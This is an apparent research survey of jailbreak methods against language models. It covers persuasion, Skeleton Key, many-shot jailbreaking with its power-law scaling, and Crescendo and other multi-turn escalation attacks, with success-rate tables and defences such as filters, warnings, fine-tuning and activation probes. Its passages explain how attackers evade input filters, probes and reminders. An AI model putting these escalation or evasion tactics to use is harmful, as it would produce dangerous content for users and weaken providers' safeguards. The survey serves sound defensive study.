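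Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance with a request for a steroid recipe rose from 6% to 66% when the request came from "your sister" instead of a stranger. The researchers said compliance dropped sharply when newer models detected a persuasion tactic, so they hid the time pressure in a long list of dull technical data.

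Larger models seem to resist attacks better. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) included single-message persuasion attacks that could not adapt. These succeeded in 3.00% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.42% on Fable 5, but 7.63% on the later Fable 5.1. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judges found the answer harmful, a much stricter standard than partial compliance.

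### Microsoft's four layers

Microsoft recommended supplementing the model's own safeguards with an input filter, a carefully written system message, an output filter and abuse monitoring, which looks for recurring signs of misuse. These measures can act at different points in a Skeleton Key attack.

| Layer | Request to add a rule | Model's agreement | Direct harmful request | Answer with a warning |
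|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Can recognise the trick | Too early to see it | Can recognise the harm | Too early to see it |
| System message | Can lead the model to decline | No separate check | Can lead the model to decline | No separate check |
| Output filter | Not its target | Sees only harmless text | Not its target | Can recognise the harm |
| Abuse monitoring | Can record it | Can record it | Can record it | Can record it, perhaps after delivery |

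According to Microsoft, its input filter, Prompt Shields, looks for four kinds of attack: changing the system's rules, inserting false conversation, replacing the model's persona and asking for encoded output. DAN fits the persona category. Skeleton Key fits the rules category, although Microsoft's *Prompt Shields* documentation describes that category mainly as requests for an assistant without rules or limits, and Skeleton Key asks for an extra rule. Microsoft reported that Prompt Shields blocks Skeleton Key but gave no detection rate. It also advised customers to choose the strictest threshold, which would normally increase false positives. If Prompt Shields misses the first message, a content filter can still catch the second, which is a plain harmful request, without having to detect the jailbreak.

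The system message is not a detector, and its benefit depends on the model and the wording. McCauley and colleagues added clauses telling the model to ignore attempts to override a rule, and average compliance rose from 78.3% to 93.2%. General safety instructions may be less useful. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested 13 models with eight kinds of system message. They separated two quantities:

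d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of unsafe requests the model refuses, F is the share of safe requests it refuses, and z converts each share to a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means the model separates safe from unsafe requests better, and a lower c means it refuses more requests of both kinds.

The average c was 0.30 with messages that stressed refusal and 0.55 with messages that stressed answering, but d′ changed much less. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, lowering c from 0.55 to 0.30 would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 82%, and of safe ones from about 4% to 7%. The test used ordinary requests and no jailbreaks, so it doesn't show how well such messages would stop Skeleton Key.

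An output filter has an advantage here, because the attack openly produces the forbidden text and the warning in front doesn't hide anything.

Microsoft argued that abuse monitoring, as a separate AI system, "avoids being influenced by malicious instructions". Separation helps because the monitor isn't operating under the attacker's new rule, but it still has to process text that the attacker wrote. Guo and colleagues tested a related arrangement in which a second copy of their trained model checked each answer. Human attackers then succeeded on 7.1% of tasks, down from 11.7%.

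## Many-shot jailbreaking: evidence from scaling experiments

### Learning from examples in the prompt

In the persuasion experiments, models were more likely to answer a restricted question if they had just answered an easier one. Many-shot jailbreaking extends this to hundreds of questions and answers, which the attacker writes in advance and presents to the model as an earlier conversation.

The attack depends on in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). For example, if a prompt lists English words with their French translations and ends with a new English word, the model will usually translate that word without being instructed to.

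In a many-shot attack, each example, or "shot", is an invented exchange in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant provides it. The attacker's real question comes last. The model usually still refuses after a handful of examples, but after hundreds, the pattern of compliance can outweigh its safety training. Unlike a DAN or Skeleton Key prompt, a many-shot prompt doesn't have to tell the model to behave differently.

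Prompts this long became possible only when context windows grew. According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a typical window held about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023, and by April 2024 some models could take 1,000,000 or more.

### Results on Claude 2.0

Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) report the main experiments in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*. They used a model without safety training to write thousands of harmful questions in four categories, along with compliant answers. They then attacked Anthropic's Claude 2.0 with prompts of different lengths. A separately prompted Claude 2.0 classified each reply as a refusal or potentially harmful, with about 98% accuracy on 2,000 human-labelled replies. The table shows the percentage of harmful replies.

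| Shots | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 16 | 0.0 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 32 | 3.9 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| 64 | 13.7 | 36.7 | 33.2 | 31.3 |
| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

Anil and colleagues report that the attack doesn't work at all with 5 shots and works consistently with 256. "Consistently" overstates the result for these requests, because the model still refused many of them at 205 shots. But success was still rising at the longest prompts, which had nearly 70,000 tokens. Insults were easier to obtain. About eight examples of a rude assistant made Claude 2.0 insult users in more than half of its replies to harmless questions, and 256 examples raised this above 90%.

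The attack also worked on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. With more than 128 shots, all of them gave the undesirable answer nearly every time. However, this test used yes/no questions about psychopathic traits, and a "yes" to one of those is much less alarming than instructions for making a weapon.

Some of the team repeated the Claude 2.0 experiment with separate code and 200 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests for testing jailbreaks. With 128 shots, the attack succeeded on 31% of the requests. The best earlier attack in the comparison succeeded on 2%.

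An attacker who wants to learn about biological weapons can't easily write hundreds of correct answers on that subject, so it matters whether examples on other topics work. The researchers tested this with deception as the target topic. Examples about discrimination alone had little effect, but a mixture of every category except deception worked about as well as examples about deception. For most other categories, leaving out the target topic made the attack weaker, though it still succeeded more often as examples were added. The researchers suggest that a long and varied enough prompt might work as a universal jailbreak.

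### The power law

Success rates give little information when an attack almost never works. A model that would comply once in a thousand attempts and one that would comply once in a million will probably both score zero. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the probability that the model assigned to particular harmful replies. They took the negative logarithm of this probability, which is zero when the model is certain to give the reply and grows as the reply becomes less likely. Its average followed a simple formula:

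−E[log P(harmful reply | n shots)] = C·n^(−α) + K

- n is the number of shots.
- P is the probability of the harmful reply after n shots, and E means the average over many questions and sets of examples.
- C sets the height of the curve. A higher C means the attacker starts further from success.
- α, the exponent, sets how quickly the curve falls as the attacker adds examples.
- K is the level that the curve approaches but never goes below, however many examples there are.

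Suppose that K is zero and that the attacker needs the average to fall to some level L. Rearranging the formula gives the number of shots required:

n = (C/L)^(1/α)

Take L = 1, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 37%. The table uses invented values of C and α.

| C | α | Shots needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 16 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 64 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 256 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 4,096 |

With α at 0.5, doubling C makes the attack four times as long. That is an obstacle, but some context windows grew about 250-fold in little more than a year. Halving α has a much larger effect because it squares the number of examples required. If α fell to zero, adding examples would have no effect, and if K rose above L, no number of examples would be enough.

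Real values can be far from these. They were in the hundreds for paragraph-length answers, because any particular paragraph is improbable even when the model would write something similar. The formula therefore describes how an attack strengthens, but the success rate must be measured separately.

### Why fine-tuning only delayed the attack

Anil and colleagues used the law to check whether more training would solve the problem. Ordinary safety training, whether from example answers or from rewards, raised C but did not reduce α. They then trained models specifically to give harmless replies to many-shot attacks. This made the models less likely to give a harmful reply to a question asked on its own, but each added example still weakened their resistance at about the same rate. K did not change noticeably either. In the worked example, the attack would need 64 shots instead of 16. Anthropic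 concluded that fine-tuning had "merely delayed the jailbreak".

This conclusion is partly an extrapolation. The targeted training used attacks of up to 10 shots, and the tests of supervised fine-tuning went up to 30. Scaling experiments can predict the effect of longer attacks from shorter ones, but only if the trend continues beyond the tested range. The paper also reports no error bars.

The researchers accept that a delay might be enough for a model with a limited context window. But an attacker can undo some of the delay by combining methods. Adding an enthusiastic opening to every example answer and to the final one, a trick based on competing objectives, made the attack more successful at every length tested. If such a trick lowered C from 8 back to 4, the attacker in the worked example would again need only 16 shots.

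Two other findings suggest the problem is hard to remove. In-context learning followed similar curves on harmless tasks, such as trivia and logic questions, so training that stops a model from learning harmful patterns might also stop it from learning useful ones. Larger versions of Claude 2.0 had higher exponents, meaning they learned faster from the examples.

*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for why safety training raises the starting point without slowing the learning. On this account, a model behaves as if it begins with a guess about what kind of text it is reading and updates the guess after each example. Suppose the initial odds are a million to one against the text showing an assistant that complies with harmful requests, and each example doubles the odds in its favour. After 20 examples the odds are about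 even, because 2^20 is just over a million. If safety training makes the initial odds a billion to one, the attacker needs about 30 examples to reach even odds.

A comparison of Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning fits this account. The tuning lowered the initial probability of harmful behaviour, but enough examples still brought it back. Across seven instruction-tuned models, including this one, the Bayesian formula and the power law fitted the data about equally well, so Arora and colleagues don't claim to have proved that models work this way. Anil and colleagues found that a modified power law fitted some of their own results better. The exact shape of the curve is therefore uncertain, but under all these formulas, more examples make the harmful reply more likely.

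### Training that flattens the curve

In a later paper, *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) did reduce the exponent by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 examples, including attacks with dozens of harmful exchanges followed by an appropriate reply. Panickssery also worked on the original study.

They combined this training with a change to the input. Chat models use special markers to separate the user's turns from the assistant's, and a provider can delete these markers from anything a user submits, so an attacker has to invent substitutes. Half of the attacks in the training data used invented markers, so that the model would learn to resist them too.

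The training made the curve much flatter on four sets of test questions, and in most cases removed the downward slope. With 48 shots and the normal markers, the share of appropriate replies rose from about 55% to 98% on one set of harmful questions and from about 4% to 98% on the test for insults. Even without the extra training, deleting the markers stopped nearly all the jailbreaks on the three sets of harmful questions, but was much less effective against insults.

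The tuned model learned a harmless number task from examples as well as before and refused fewer harmless requests. The main drawback was in long, ordinary conversations, where AI judges usually preferred the original model's style.

Ackerman and Panickssery think their training worked better than the earlier attempts because it included the invented markers. Without them, the model's resistance did not extend beyond the kinds of attack in its training data. The longer attacks in their training data may also have helped. But they tested only one small model, with prompts of at most 8,192 tokens. They suspect that it resisted some attacks only because it couldn't make sense of the unfamiliar markers, which a larger model might understand. On one set of questions, the curve still sloped downwards after training, and they projected that about 256 shots would jailbreak the tuned model.

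### Adding text to the prompt

Anil and colleagues had more success with adding text to the prompt, which leaves the model unchanged. Without a defence, 205-shot attacks succeeded 61% of the time. Putting 20 examples of refusals at the start lowered the rate only to 54%. A warning that the question might be a trick and that the model was free to refuse, placed both before and after the attack, lowered it to 2%.

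The paper describes the experiment behind the drop from 61% to 2% as using only the warning text, with no classifier. Anthropic's post could be read as crediting a classifier, because it attributes the drop to one of several methods that involve "classification and modification of the prompt", without naming it. The paper is unclear about which questions the test used. Its main text refers to the deception category, while its appendix describes 256 questions from all four categories. The 61% starting point fits the appendix better, since the average across the categories at 205 shots was 59% and the rate for deception was 73%.

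The researchers did not measure how often the warning made Claude refuse harmless requests, and left that to future work. A warning at the end of every prompt could cause such refusals, especially of questions that only sound dangerous.

The position of the added text may explain much of the difference between the two defences, since the 20 refusals in the earlier experiment were all at the start, whereas part of the warning came last. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added a single example of a refusal to attacks on Llama-3.1-8B. The attacks succeeded 63.5% of the time with no defence, 58.0% with the refusal at the start, 42.5% with it in the middle, and 4.2% with it at the very end, after the attacker's question. Placing it at the end barely increased refusals of harmless requests, which rose from 9.0% to 9.2% on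 one test of excessive caution and from 8.0% to 8.4% on another.

### Does length matter more than the examples?

In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) challenge the explanation that many-shot attacks work because models learn from harmful examples. They tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, using 50 questions that models had refused to answer without an attack.

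In most of the tests, the attack success rate was high at around 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell, then rose again near the maximum length. Prompt length mattered more than the number of examples, and covering a wide range of topics gave no consistent advantage. Harmless examples often worked as well as harmful ones, and they worked better on the Llama models. Meaningless filler text could also work.

However, most of these prompts also contained an instruction meant to weaken the model's rules. When a safe instruction replaced it, the models mostly resisted, though attacks succeeded somewhat more often near the maximum length. The experiments may therefore show that a long prompt makes a model more vulnerable to another jailbreak, which is a different effect from learning to copy harmful answers.

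Some evidence also suggests that both effects are real. In the version of Llama-3.1-8B without instruction tuning, harmful examples raised the success rate and harmless ones had little effect, as the original theory predicts. Harmless examples were more effective than harmful ones only in the tuned version. Meta had reported training Llama 3.1 against many-shot attacks, which could explain why harmful examples lost their advantage while other long prompts kept working.

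### Newer models

Tests of later commercial models have so far not shown many-shot attacks becoming more dangerous as models improve. The finding that larger models learn faster from harmful examples had suggested they would. Chen and colleagues measured success rates of about 10% on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, against 63.5% on Llama-3.1-8B and 39.5% on Qwen2.5-7B. On GPT-4o, many-shot attacks did much worse than Crescendo, which succeeded 46% of the time on the same requests. With 256 shots, the rate was 10.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% on DeepSeek-V3. These rates had still risen with the number of examples. The paper gives conflicting shot counts for some of its results on the small models, so the exact comparison is uncertain.

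*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* similarly reports that o1-preview and o1-mini, OpenAI's early reasoning models, were only slightly susceptible to many-shot attacks requesting harmful help.

These results don't refute the original finding about size, which came from comparing models from one family with similar training. Commercial models differ from small open ones in their safety training and sometimes in the filters around them, and their developers had known about the attack since at least April 2024. A larger model may learn faster from the examples and still be safer because its developer has done more to protect it.

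The strongest recent models also resist jailbreaks of other kinds. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. Its searches found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These results are evidence of general robustness, but little evidence of how any of the four models would respond to a many-shot attack that filled its context window.

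### What a detector can see

A many-shot prompt has three conspicuous features: its length, its repeated dialogue and the harmful material in its examples.

Prompt length is the easiest sign of a many-shot attack to measure, but also the least informative. People use long context windows for books, legal files and large programs, so a detector that flagged every long prompt would mostly flag honest users. Anthropic noted that a shorter context window would prevent the attack entirely, but did not want to take long inputs away from its users.

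The repeated dialogue is more distinctive, and a simple rule can count the labels that mark each turn, but an attacker can change them. Anil and colleagues tried swapping the user and assistant labels, translating them into another language, and replacing them with "Question" and "Answer". None of these changes substantially altered the exponent, and the attacks seemed to become more effective, possibly because the new formats looked less like the conversations in the model's safety training.

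The model can learn the meaning of arbitrary labels. When the researchers used "banana" for the user and "orange" for the assistant, the model's internal representations of the two words came to match the correct roles within a few exchanges. A rule based on fixed labels can't adapt to new ones. It would also flag harmless prompts with the same form, such as customer-service transcripts that a company wants summarised.

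The harmful content of the examples is a better signal. A filter for harmful answers doesn't have to be designed for many-shot jailbreaking, and it only has to detect one of the hundreds in the prompt. If the prompt is too long for the filter, the provider can split it and check each piece separately, because an ordinary many-shot attack has harmful exchanges throughout. The filter would still produce some false positives, for instance when a moderation team asks a model to sort abusive messages.

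If the attacker uses harmless or meaningless filler, as Kim and colleagues did in their tests, a content filter has to recognise the malicious instruction or the final question. Perplexity filters, which look for improbable text, do little against the standard attack because its examples are ordinary sentences. In Chen and colleagues' test on Llama-3.1-8B, a perplexity filter lowered the attack's success rate only from 63.5% to 56.5%.

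A detector that uses the model's internal state faces another difficulty. Chen and colleagues gave two small models the same harmful question after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 harmful examples. With each increase, the internal state at the end of the prompt moved further from the region typical of harmful requests and closer to that of harmless ones, and by 16 examples it was on the harmless side. A probe trained only on short prompts could therefore miss the question for the same reason that the model answers it.

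An output filter avoids most of these problems, because a successful attack still produces a harmful answer, whatever labels, examples or filler the attacker puts in the prompt.

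## Crescendo and other multi-turn jailbreaks: evidence from attack experiments

### How the conversation escalates

*Great, Now Write an Article About That* (2024), by Russinovich, Salem and Eldan of Microsoft, introduced Crescendo, an attack in which the user steers a real conversation with the model towards the forbidden answer in small steps. In a many-shot attack, by contrast, the attacker invents both sides of the earlier conversation.

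In the earlier example of a model trained never to reveal the endings of detective novels, a user who asks for the murderer's name gets a refusal. Another user asks what kinds of culprit the author tends to choose, and the model lists several. The user asks how the second kind might apply to a particular book, then asks the model to turn that answer into a short scene, and finally asks for changes that bring the scene closer to the real last chapter. This user never has to ask who the murderer is, because phrases like "that answer" and "the scene" refer to text the model has already written.

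Russinovich and colleagues compare Crescendo to the foot-in-the-door technique, in which people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. They also give a more mechanical explanation, that models tend to follow patterns and give weight to recent text, especially text they generated. Because the user's messages are ordinary questions, they contain no recognizable jailbreak text, like the DAN prompt, for an input filter to match.

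The researchers first ran the attack by hand on seven chat systems and models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 70B, with ten tasks and up to four attempts at each. They succeeded in 69 of the 70 pairings of task and system. In two of these, both on Google's Gemini, the answer triggered an output filter, and the researchers confirmed the jailbreak through an API without the filter. Some of the tasks were mild, such as writing a profane rant about inflation, and a model might sometimes do those when asked directly.

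### Leaving out steps

To find out whether the earlier steps matter, the researchers removed some of them. They used Llama 2 70B, an open model whose exact probabilities they could see, and a conversation of three messages. The first message asked about swearing in general, the second about one particular swear word, and the third for a paragraph using that word. They measured compliance by the probability that the reply would begin with "Sure", and refusal by the probability that it would begin with "I", as in "I cannot".

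| Messages sent | Compliance with the last message |
|---|---|
| Second only | 36.2% |
| First, then second | 99.99% |
| Second, then third | 17.3% |
| First, second, then third | 99.9% |
| First, second, then the third reworded to name the word | Under 1% |

In the last two rows, the conversation up to the final request was the same and the two requests meant the same thing, but Llama 2 almost always complied with one and almost never with the other. So besides building up to the request, the user had to refer back to the model's text instead of naming the subject. This suggests that Llama 2's refusals depended heavily on the wording of the latest message. A filter that checks only that message would have the same weakness.

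The drop to 17.3% without the first message is harder to interpret, because leaving that message out may also have changed the model's reply to the second. When the researchers added that reply to the conversation one sentence at a time, the chance of compliance rose with nearly every sentence, except where the model had noted that the word was controversial. One sentence had more influence than the rest, but the chance still reached 100% without it. They repeatedly removed the most influential sentence and got similar results, so the effect seems to come from the accumulated text rather than any one phrase.

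This is good evidence of causation for one short conversation with one model. Qi and colleagues found that refusal depends on an answer's first tokens, so "Sure" is a reasonable measure of compliance. But the task was mild, and a model may have had much more training to refuse requests about weapons, however the user words them.

### The automated trials

For a larger test, the researchers built Crescendomation, a program that uses GPT-4 as the attacker. GPT-4 writes each message using the target's last reply and a summary of the earlier ones. It also judges how far each reply fulfils the task, and a second GPT-4 judge checks the first one's reasoning. If the target refuses, the program deletes the refused message from the conversation and tries another, up to ten times.

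This deletion, called backtracking, keeps the target model's refusals out of its context. The provider still receives the deleted messages, so its abuse monitoring could count them. How much backtracking helps depends on the task. The attack got GPT-4 to write an article on an election topic every time without backtracking, but a racist manifesto was difficult to obtain.

The researchers ran the program ten times on each of 50 tasks from AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, with up to ten rounds per run. They compared it with many-shot jailbreaking and three other attacks: PAIR, which repeatedly rewrites a single prompt; the Contextual Interaction Attack, which plans a series of lead-up questions in advance; and Chain of Attack, another multi-turn method. The table shows the average success rate and the share of tasks with at least one success, both in percent.

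| Attack | GPT-4, average | GPT-4, at least once | Gemini Pro, average | Gemini Pro, at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 56.2 | 98 | 82.6 | 100 |
| PAIR | 40.0 | 76 | 33.0 | 80 |
| Many-shot | 37.0 | 86 | 35.4 | 88 |
| Contextual Interaction Attack | 35.6 | 82 | 42.4 | 92 |
| Chain of Attack | 22.0 | 22 | 24.0 | 24 |

The average is the share of all 500 runs that succeeded, while the other figure is the share of tasks with at least one success in ten runs. The second can be much higher, because a task with a 10% chance of success per run has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The gap also depends on how much success rates vary between tasks. If every many-shot run on GPT-4 had the same 37% chance of success, about 99% of tasks would have succeeded at least once. Only 86% did, so some tasks must have been much harder than others.

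The at-least-once rate is the relevant measure for someone who needs one harmful answer and can keep trying. The average better indicates how many failures would come first. Even a single run gives the attack more than one chance, since it counts as a success if the judge accepts any of its replies. Chain of Attack's at-least-once figures are not comparable with the others because the researchers used its default settings instead of repeating it ten times.

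GPT-4 was both the attacker and the judge, and in half of these trials it was also the target. The program also used the judge's scores to choose its next message, so it could have exploited any leniency in the judge. The researchers checked the highest-scoring answers by hand, which removes some false successes but not necessarily all.

In a separate test with 15 tasks and five models, the program's fastest success for each combination of task and model usually took fewer than five turns. In 13 of the 75 combinations, its first message was enough at least once, so a multi-turn attack sometimes succeeds without escalating.

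### The comparison with many-shot jailbreaking

Crescendo's lead over many-shot jailbreaking is less certain than the table suggests, because the Microsoft researchers had to rebuild the many-shot attack. Its inventors had released no code and had written their examples with a private model. The public model the inventors suggested didn't produce usable examples, so the researchers took some from GPTFuzz, an earlier jailbreak dataset. They intended to use 128 examples, but these came to 33,000 tokens, more than even the larger version of GPT-4 could accept, so they cut the number to 100.

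Both changes could have weakened the many-shot attack, which gets stronger with more examples, roughly following a power law. The trials therefore compare Crescendo, run by its inventors, with a shortened reconstruction of the many-shot attack.

The same problem affects a second comparison, on 100 random tasks from HarmBench with GPT-4 as the target. Crescendo succeeded 63.2% of the time on average and at least once on 91% of tasks, compared with 38.9% and 70% for many-shot. The researchers then ran Crescendo manually on the nine tasks where it had never succeeded and obtained all nine answers, so the automated figures are not an upper limit.

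Later evidence supports the ranking, at least for GPT-4o. Chen and colleagues, who had no stake in Crescendo, also found it far more successful than many-shot attacks on that model.

### Reminders at every turn

In Anil and colleagues' test, a warning before and after a many-shot attack nearly stopped it. Russinovich and colleagues tried two defences based on the same idea, Self-Reminder and Goal Prioritization, which wrap every user message in instructions to put ethics or safety first.

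On GPT-4, the reminders reduced Crescendo's success on some of the 15 tasks, mainly those that were already difficult, such as a recipe for a toxin. They had little effect on others, including climate misinformation and a violent story. Allowing 20 turns and 20 backtracks instead of 10 restored some of the lost success, and the attack then obtained a drug recipe despite Self-Reminder.

The difference probably arises because a many-shot prompt ends with an openly harmful question, which the model can recognise once a warning draws attention to it. In Crescendo, the reminder usually surrounds a harmless-looking follow-up such as "make it more detailed", and a model that checks whether this request is ethical may reasonably conclude that it is.

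In 2025, Russinovich and Salem wrote that they knew of no defence against multi-turn jailbreaks other than output filters. The original Crescendo paper notes that filters have difficulty identifying misinformation and that an attacker can ask the model to swap characters, such as writing "$" for "s", to evade them. Some more recent detectors score the whole conversation.

### What changes inside the model

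In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) looked for the effect of escalation in the internal states of Llama-3-8B and a version of it with "circuit breakers". Circuit breakers are added through extra training that shifts the model's internal state when it produces harmful text, so that the output breaks down.

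Circuit breakers had worked well against single-message attacks in their developers' tests, where the attacks succeeded 3.8% of the time on average. But automated Crescendo attacks on ten harmful tasks succeeded 54.2% of the time against the protected model, not much less than the 64.2% against the original.

To see why, the researchers trained activation probes to tell harmful answers from harmless ones, using 2,400 single-turn exchanges of each kind. The probes correctly classified over 99% of tokens in new single-turn examples. The researchers then took five successful Crescendo conversations, kept the final harmful answer fixed, and varied how much of the conversation came before it.

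The more of the conversation the researchers included, the fewer of the answer's tokens the probes tended to label as harmful. In four of the five cases, adding one earlier exchange caused a sharp drop. By the end, the model's internal state during the harmful answer was closer to its state during harmless ones. When they replaced the conversation with a direct request for the same thing, the share of tokens labelled harmful rose again. The answer was identical throughout, so the context must have caused the change.

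They also tested how much the model's own replies contribute by blocking its access to earlier ones while it processed the final answer. In some conversations, the probes then scored the answer as more harmful, as Crescendo's inventors would expect. In others, the block had little effect, and the user's harmless-sounding messages seemed to matter more.

Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that each message keeps the model in a region of internal states associated with harmless text, where neither refusal nor the circuit breakers activate. Chen and colleagues observed a similar shift as they added examples to many-shot prompts. However, a probe trained only on single exchanges may be reacting partly to the unfamiliar length or form of a conversation, and the researchers acknowledge that it might not measure harmfulness alone. The evidence is also limited to five hand-made conversations with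 one small model. Under either explanation, near-perfect accuracy on single exchanges did not carry over to conversations, which is a practical problem for anyone building a detector.

### Echo Chamber and other variants

Echo Chamber is one of several later attacks that build on the same idea. The attacker opens with hints related to the goal and asks the model to fill in what is missing, then picks the most useful part of the reply and asks the model to expand on it. Crescendo, by contrast, starts with an innocent topic and moves toward the goal step by step.

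In *The Echo Chamber Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreak*, Alobaid, Jordà Roca and colleagues (2026) compared the Echo Chamber attack with Crescendo and DAN on seven OpenAI and Google models. They used 12 tasks, all of which the models refused when asked directly. Echo Chamber succeeded in 45.0% of cases, Crescendo in 28.6% and DAN in 9.5%. DAN never worked on the GPT models. Crescendo did better than Echo Chamber on fraud and manipulation, succeeding in 66.7% of cases compared with 50.0%.

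Three of the four researchers work for NeuralTrust, the company that invented Echo Chamber, and the test was small. On GPT-4.1, success rates of 50.0% and 16.7% correspond to six and two tasks out of 12. The results are better evidence that old role-play prompts had lost most of their power than that Echo Chamber is stronger than Crescendo.

TEMPEST runs several conversations at once and drops those that make little progress. In *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale*, Young (2025) tested it on ten models with 100 harmful requests each. It succeeded on 96–100% of the requests for six models and on 42–78% for the other four. Larger models were not consistently safer. The most resistant model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model. The attack succeeded on 42% of requests against it and on 97% against the version without extended reasoning. Young attributes the difference to reasoning,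 but the two versions may also differ in their training.

These rates depend on how much the attacker is allowed to try and on how the answers are judged. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects by running Crescendo and four other multi-turn attacks on the same 159 HarmBench requests. With each attack's original settings, Foot-in-the-Door succeeded on 86.8% of requests to GPT-4o according to its own judge, but on 17.6% when three judges had to agree. Crescendo's success rate fell much less, from 74.2% to 64.8%.

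The researchers also limited every attack to ten exchanges in total, with no restarts. This cut the success rate of the ActorBreaker attack on GPT-4o from 64.8% to 30.8%, while Crescendo's rose slightly. Under the tighter limit and with all three judges, Crescendo was the most successful attack on three of four models. On the fourth, GPT-5, its success rate was 18.3%, compared with 25.2% for X-Teaming, which uses several AI agents to plan and revise the attack.

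### Do the separate turns matter?

An attacker can sometimes get the same result without a conversation. Bullwinkel and colleagues pasted each of their five conversations, up to the last request, into a single user message. The probes' readings barely changed, and the attack generally still worked. *M2S* (2025) also reports that single prompts built from multi-turn jailbreaks can work as well as the originals or better.

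In *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024), the same attacks succeeded 21.0% of the time as single prompts and 24.1% of the time as conversations. But 41.7% of the successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus worked only as conversations, while none of those on GPT-3.5 did. Single-prompt tests can therefore miss successful attacks even when the average success rates are this close.

Some multi-turn attacks also succeed before any real escalation. *PsychJail* (2026) trained an attacker to use persuasion over up to five turns, but the median successful attack on each of the four target models took only one, partly because the training rewarded early success. *ADVERSA* (2026) reports a similar pattern without such a reward. Its 15 conversations with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 produced four jailbreaks, three of them in the first round. The fourth, on GPT-5.2, came after the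 model refused and the attacker changed its approach.

Another objection, which Alobaid and colleagues mention, is that some multi-turn attacks may work just because they give the attacker many chances. That doesn't seem to explain Crescendo's success, which held up when Zhang and colleagues limited the number of exchanges. They also replaced parts of Crescendo with parts of other attacks, and changing how it writes its messages reduced its success the most. Crescendo and X-Teaming write each message in response to the model's last reply, while the other three attacks plan their messages in advance.

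These results suggest that the attack depends on the text accumulated by the time of the final request, and that the model need not have taken part in a real conversation. A conversation is a practical way to produce that text and adjust it when the model resists.

### Results on recent models

Zhang and colleagues also built CrescendoX, which writes messages the way Crescendo does but revises and retries them using X-Teaming's rules. They tested all three attacks on 21 models, with the same limits and a single judge. The table gives each attack's success rate on the 159 requests for some of the better-known models.

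| Model | Crescendo | X-Teaming | CrescendoX |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.6 | 81.8 | 84.3 |
| GPT-5 | 25.2 | 32.7 | 38.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.9 | 40.3 | 63.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.8 | 3.1 | 24.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4 | 0.6 | 18.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 49.7 | 62.3 | 81.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.8 | 73.0 | 82.4 |

GPT-5 was much harder to jailbreak than GPT-4o, but the developers' choices clearly mattered as well as the model's age. Crescendo succeeded more than twice as often against Gemini 3 Pro, also a recent model, as against Claude Sonnet 4.5. The figures for the commercial models may include the effect of filters around the model. Two defences that rewrite or correct text gave the older models little protection. CrescendoX still succeeded on about 79% of requests to Llama 3 70B, down from 88.7%, and on more than 80% of requests to GPT-4o.

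*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a Cisco study, compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks on 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), success rates ranged from 2.2% to 64.9% for single-turn attacks and from 7.9% to 88.3% for multi-turn ones. The two tests ranked the models differently, so a buyer who looked only at single-turn scores could choose the wrong model. The multi-turn evidence is thinner. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, the study used about 30,000 single-turn prompts but only about 1,400 multi-turn conversations, or fewer than 100 per model.

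Attacks that adapt to refusals can also work without a conversation. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), cited in the Skeleton Key discussion for its persuasion results on Claude models, also tested a method that keeps rewriting one prompt and pursues the most promising versions. It succeeded on 8.5% of 7,826 harmful requests to Opus 4.8, 5.0% of those to Fable 5 and 8.8% of those to Fable 5.1. Most of these successes came within one or two rewrites. Fixed disguises, including encodings and DAN-style role-play, succeeded in less than 0.2% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The rewriting method's rates are much lower than most Crescendo rates, but they come from different requests and a stricter panel of judges, so they don't show that rewriting a prompt is the weaker method.

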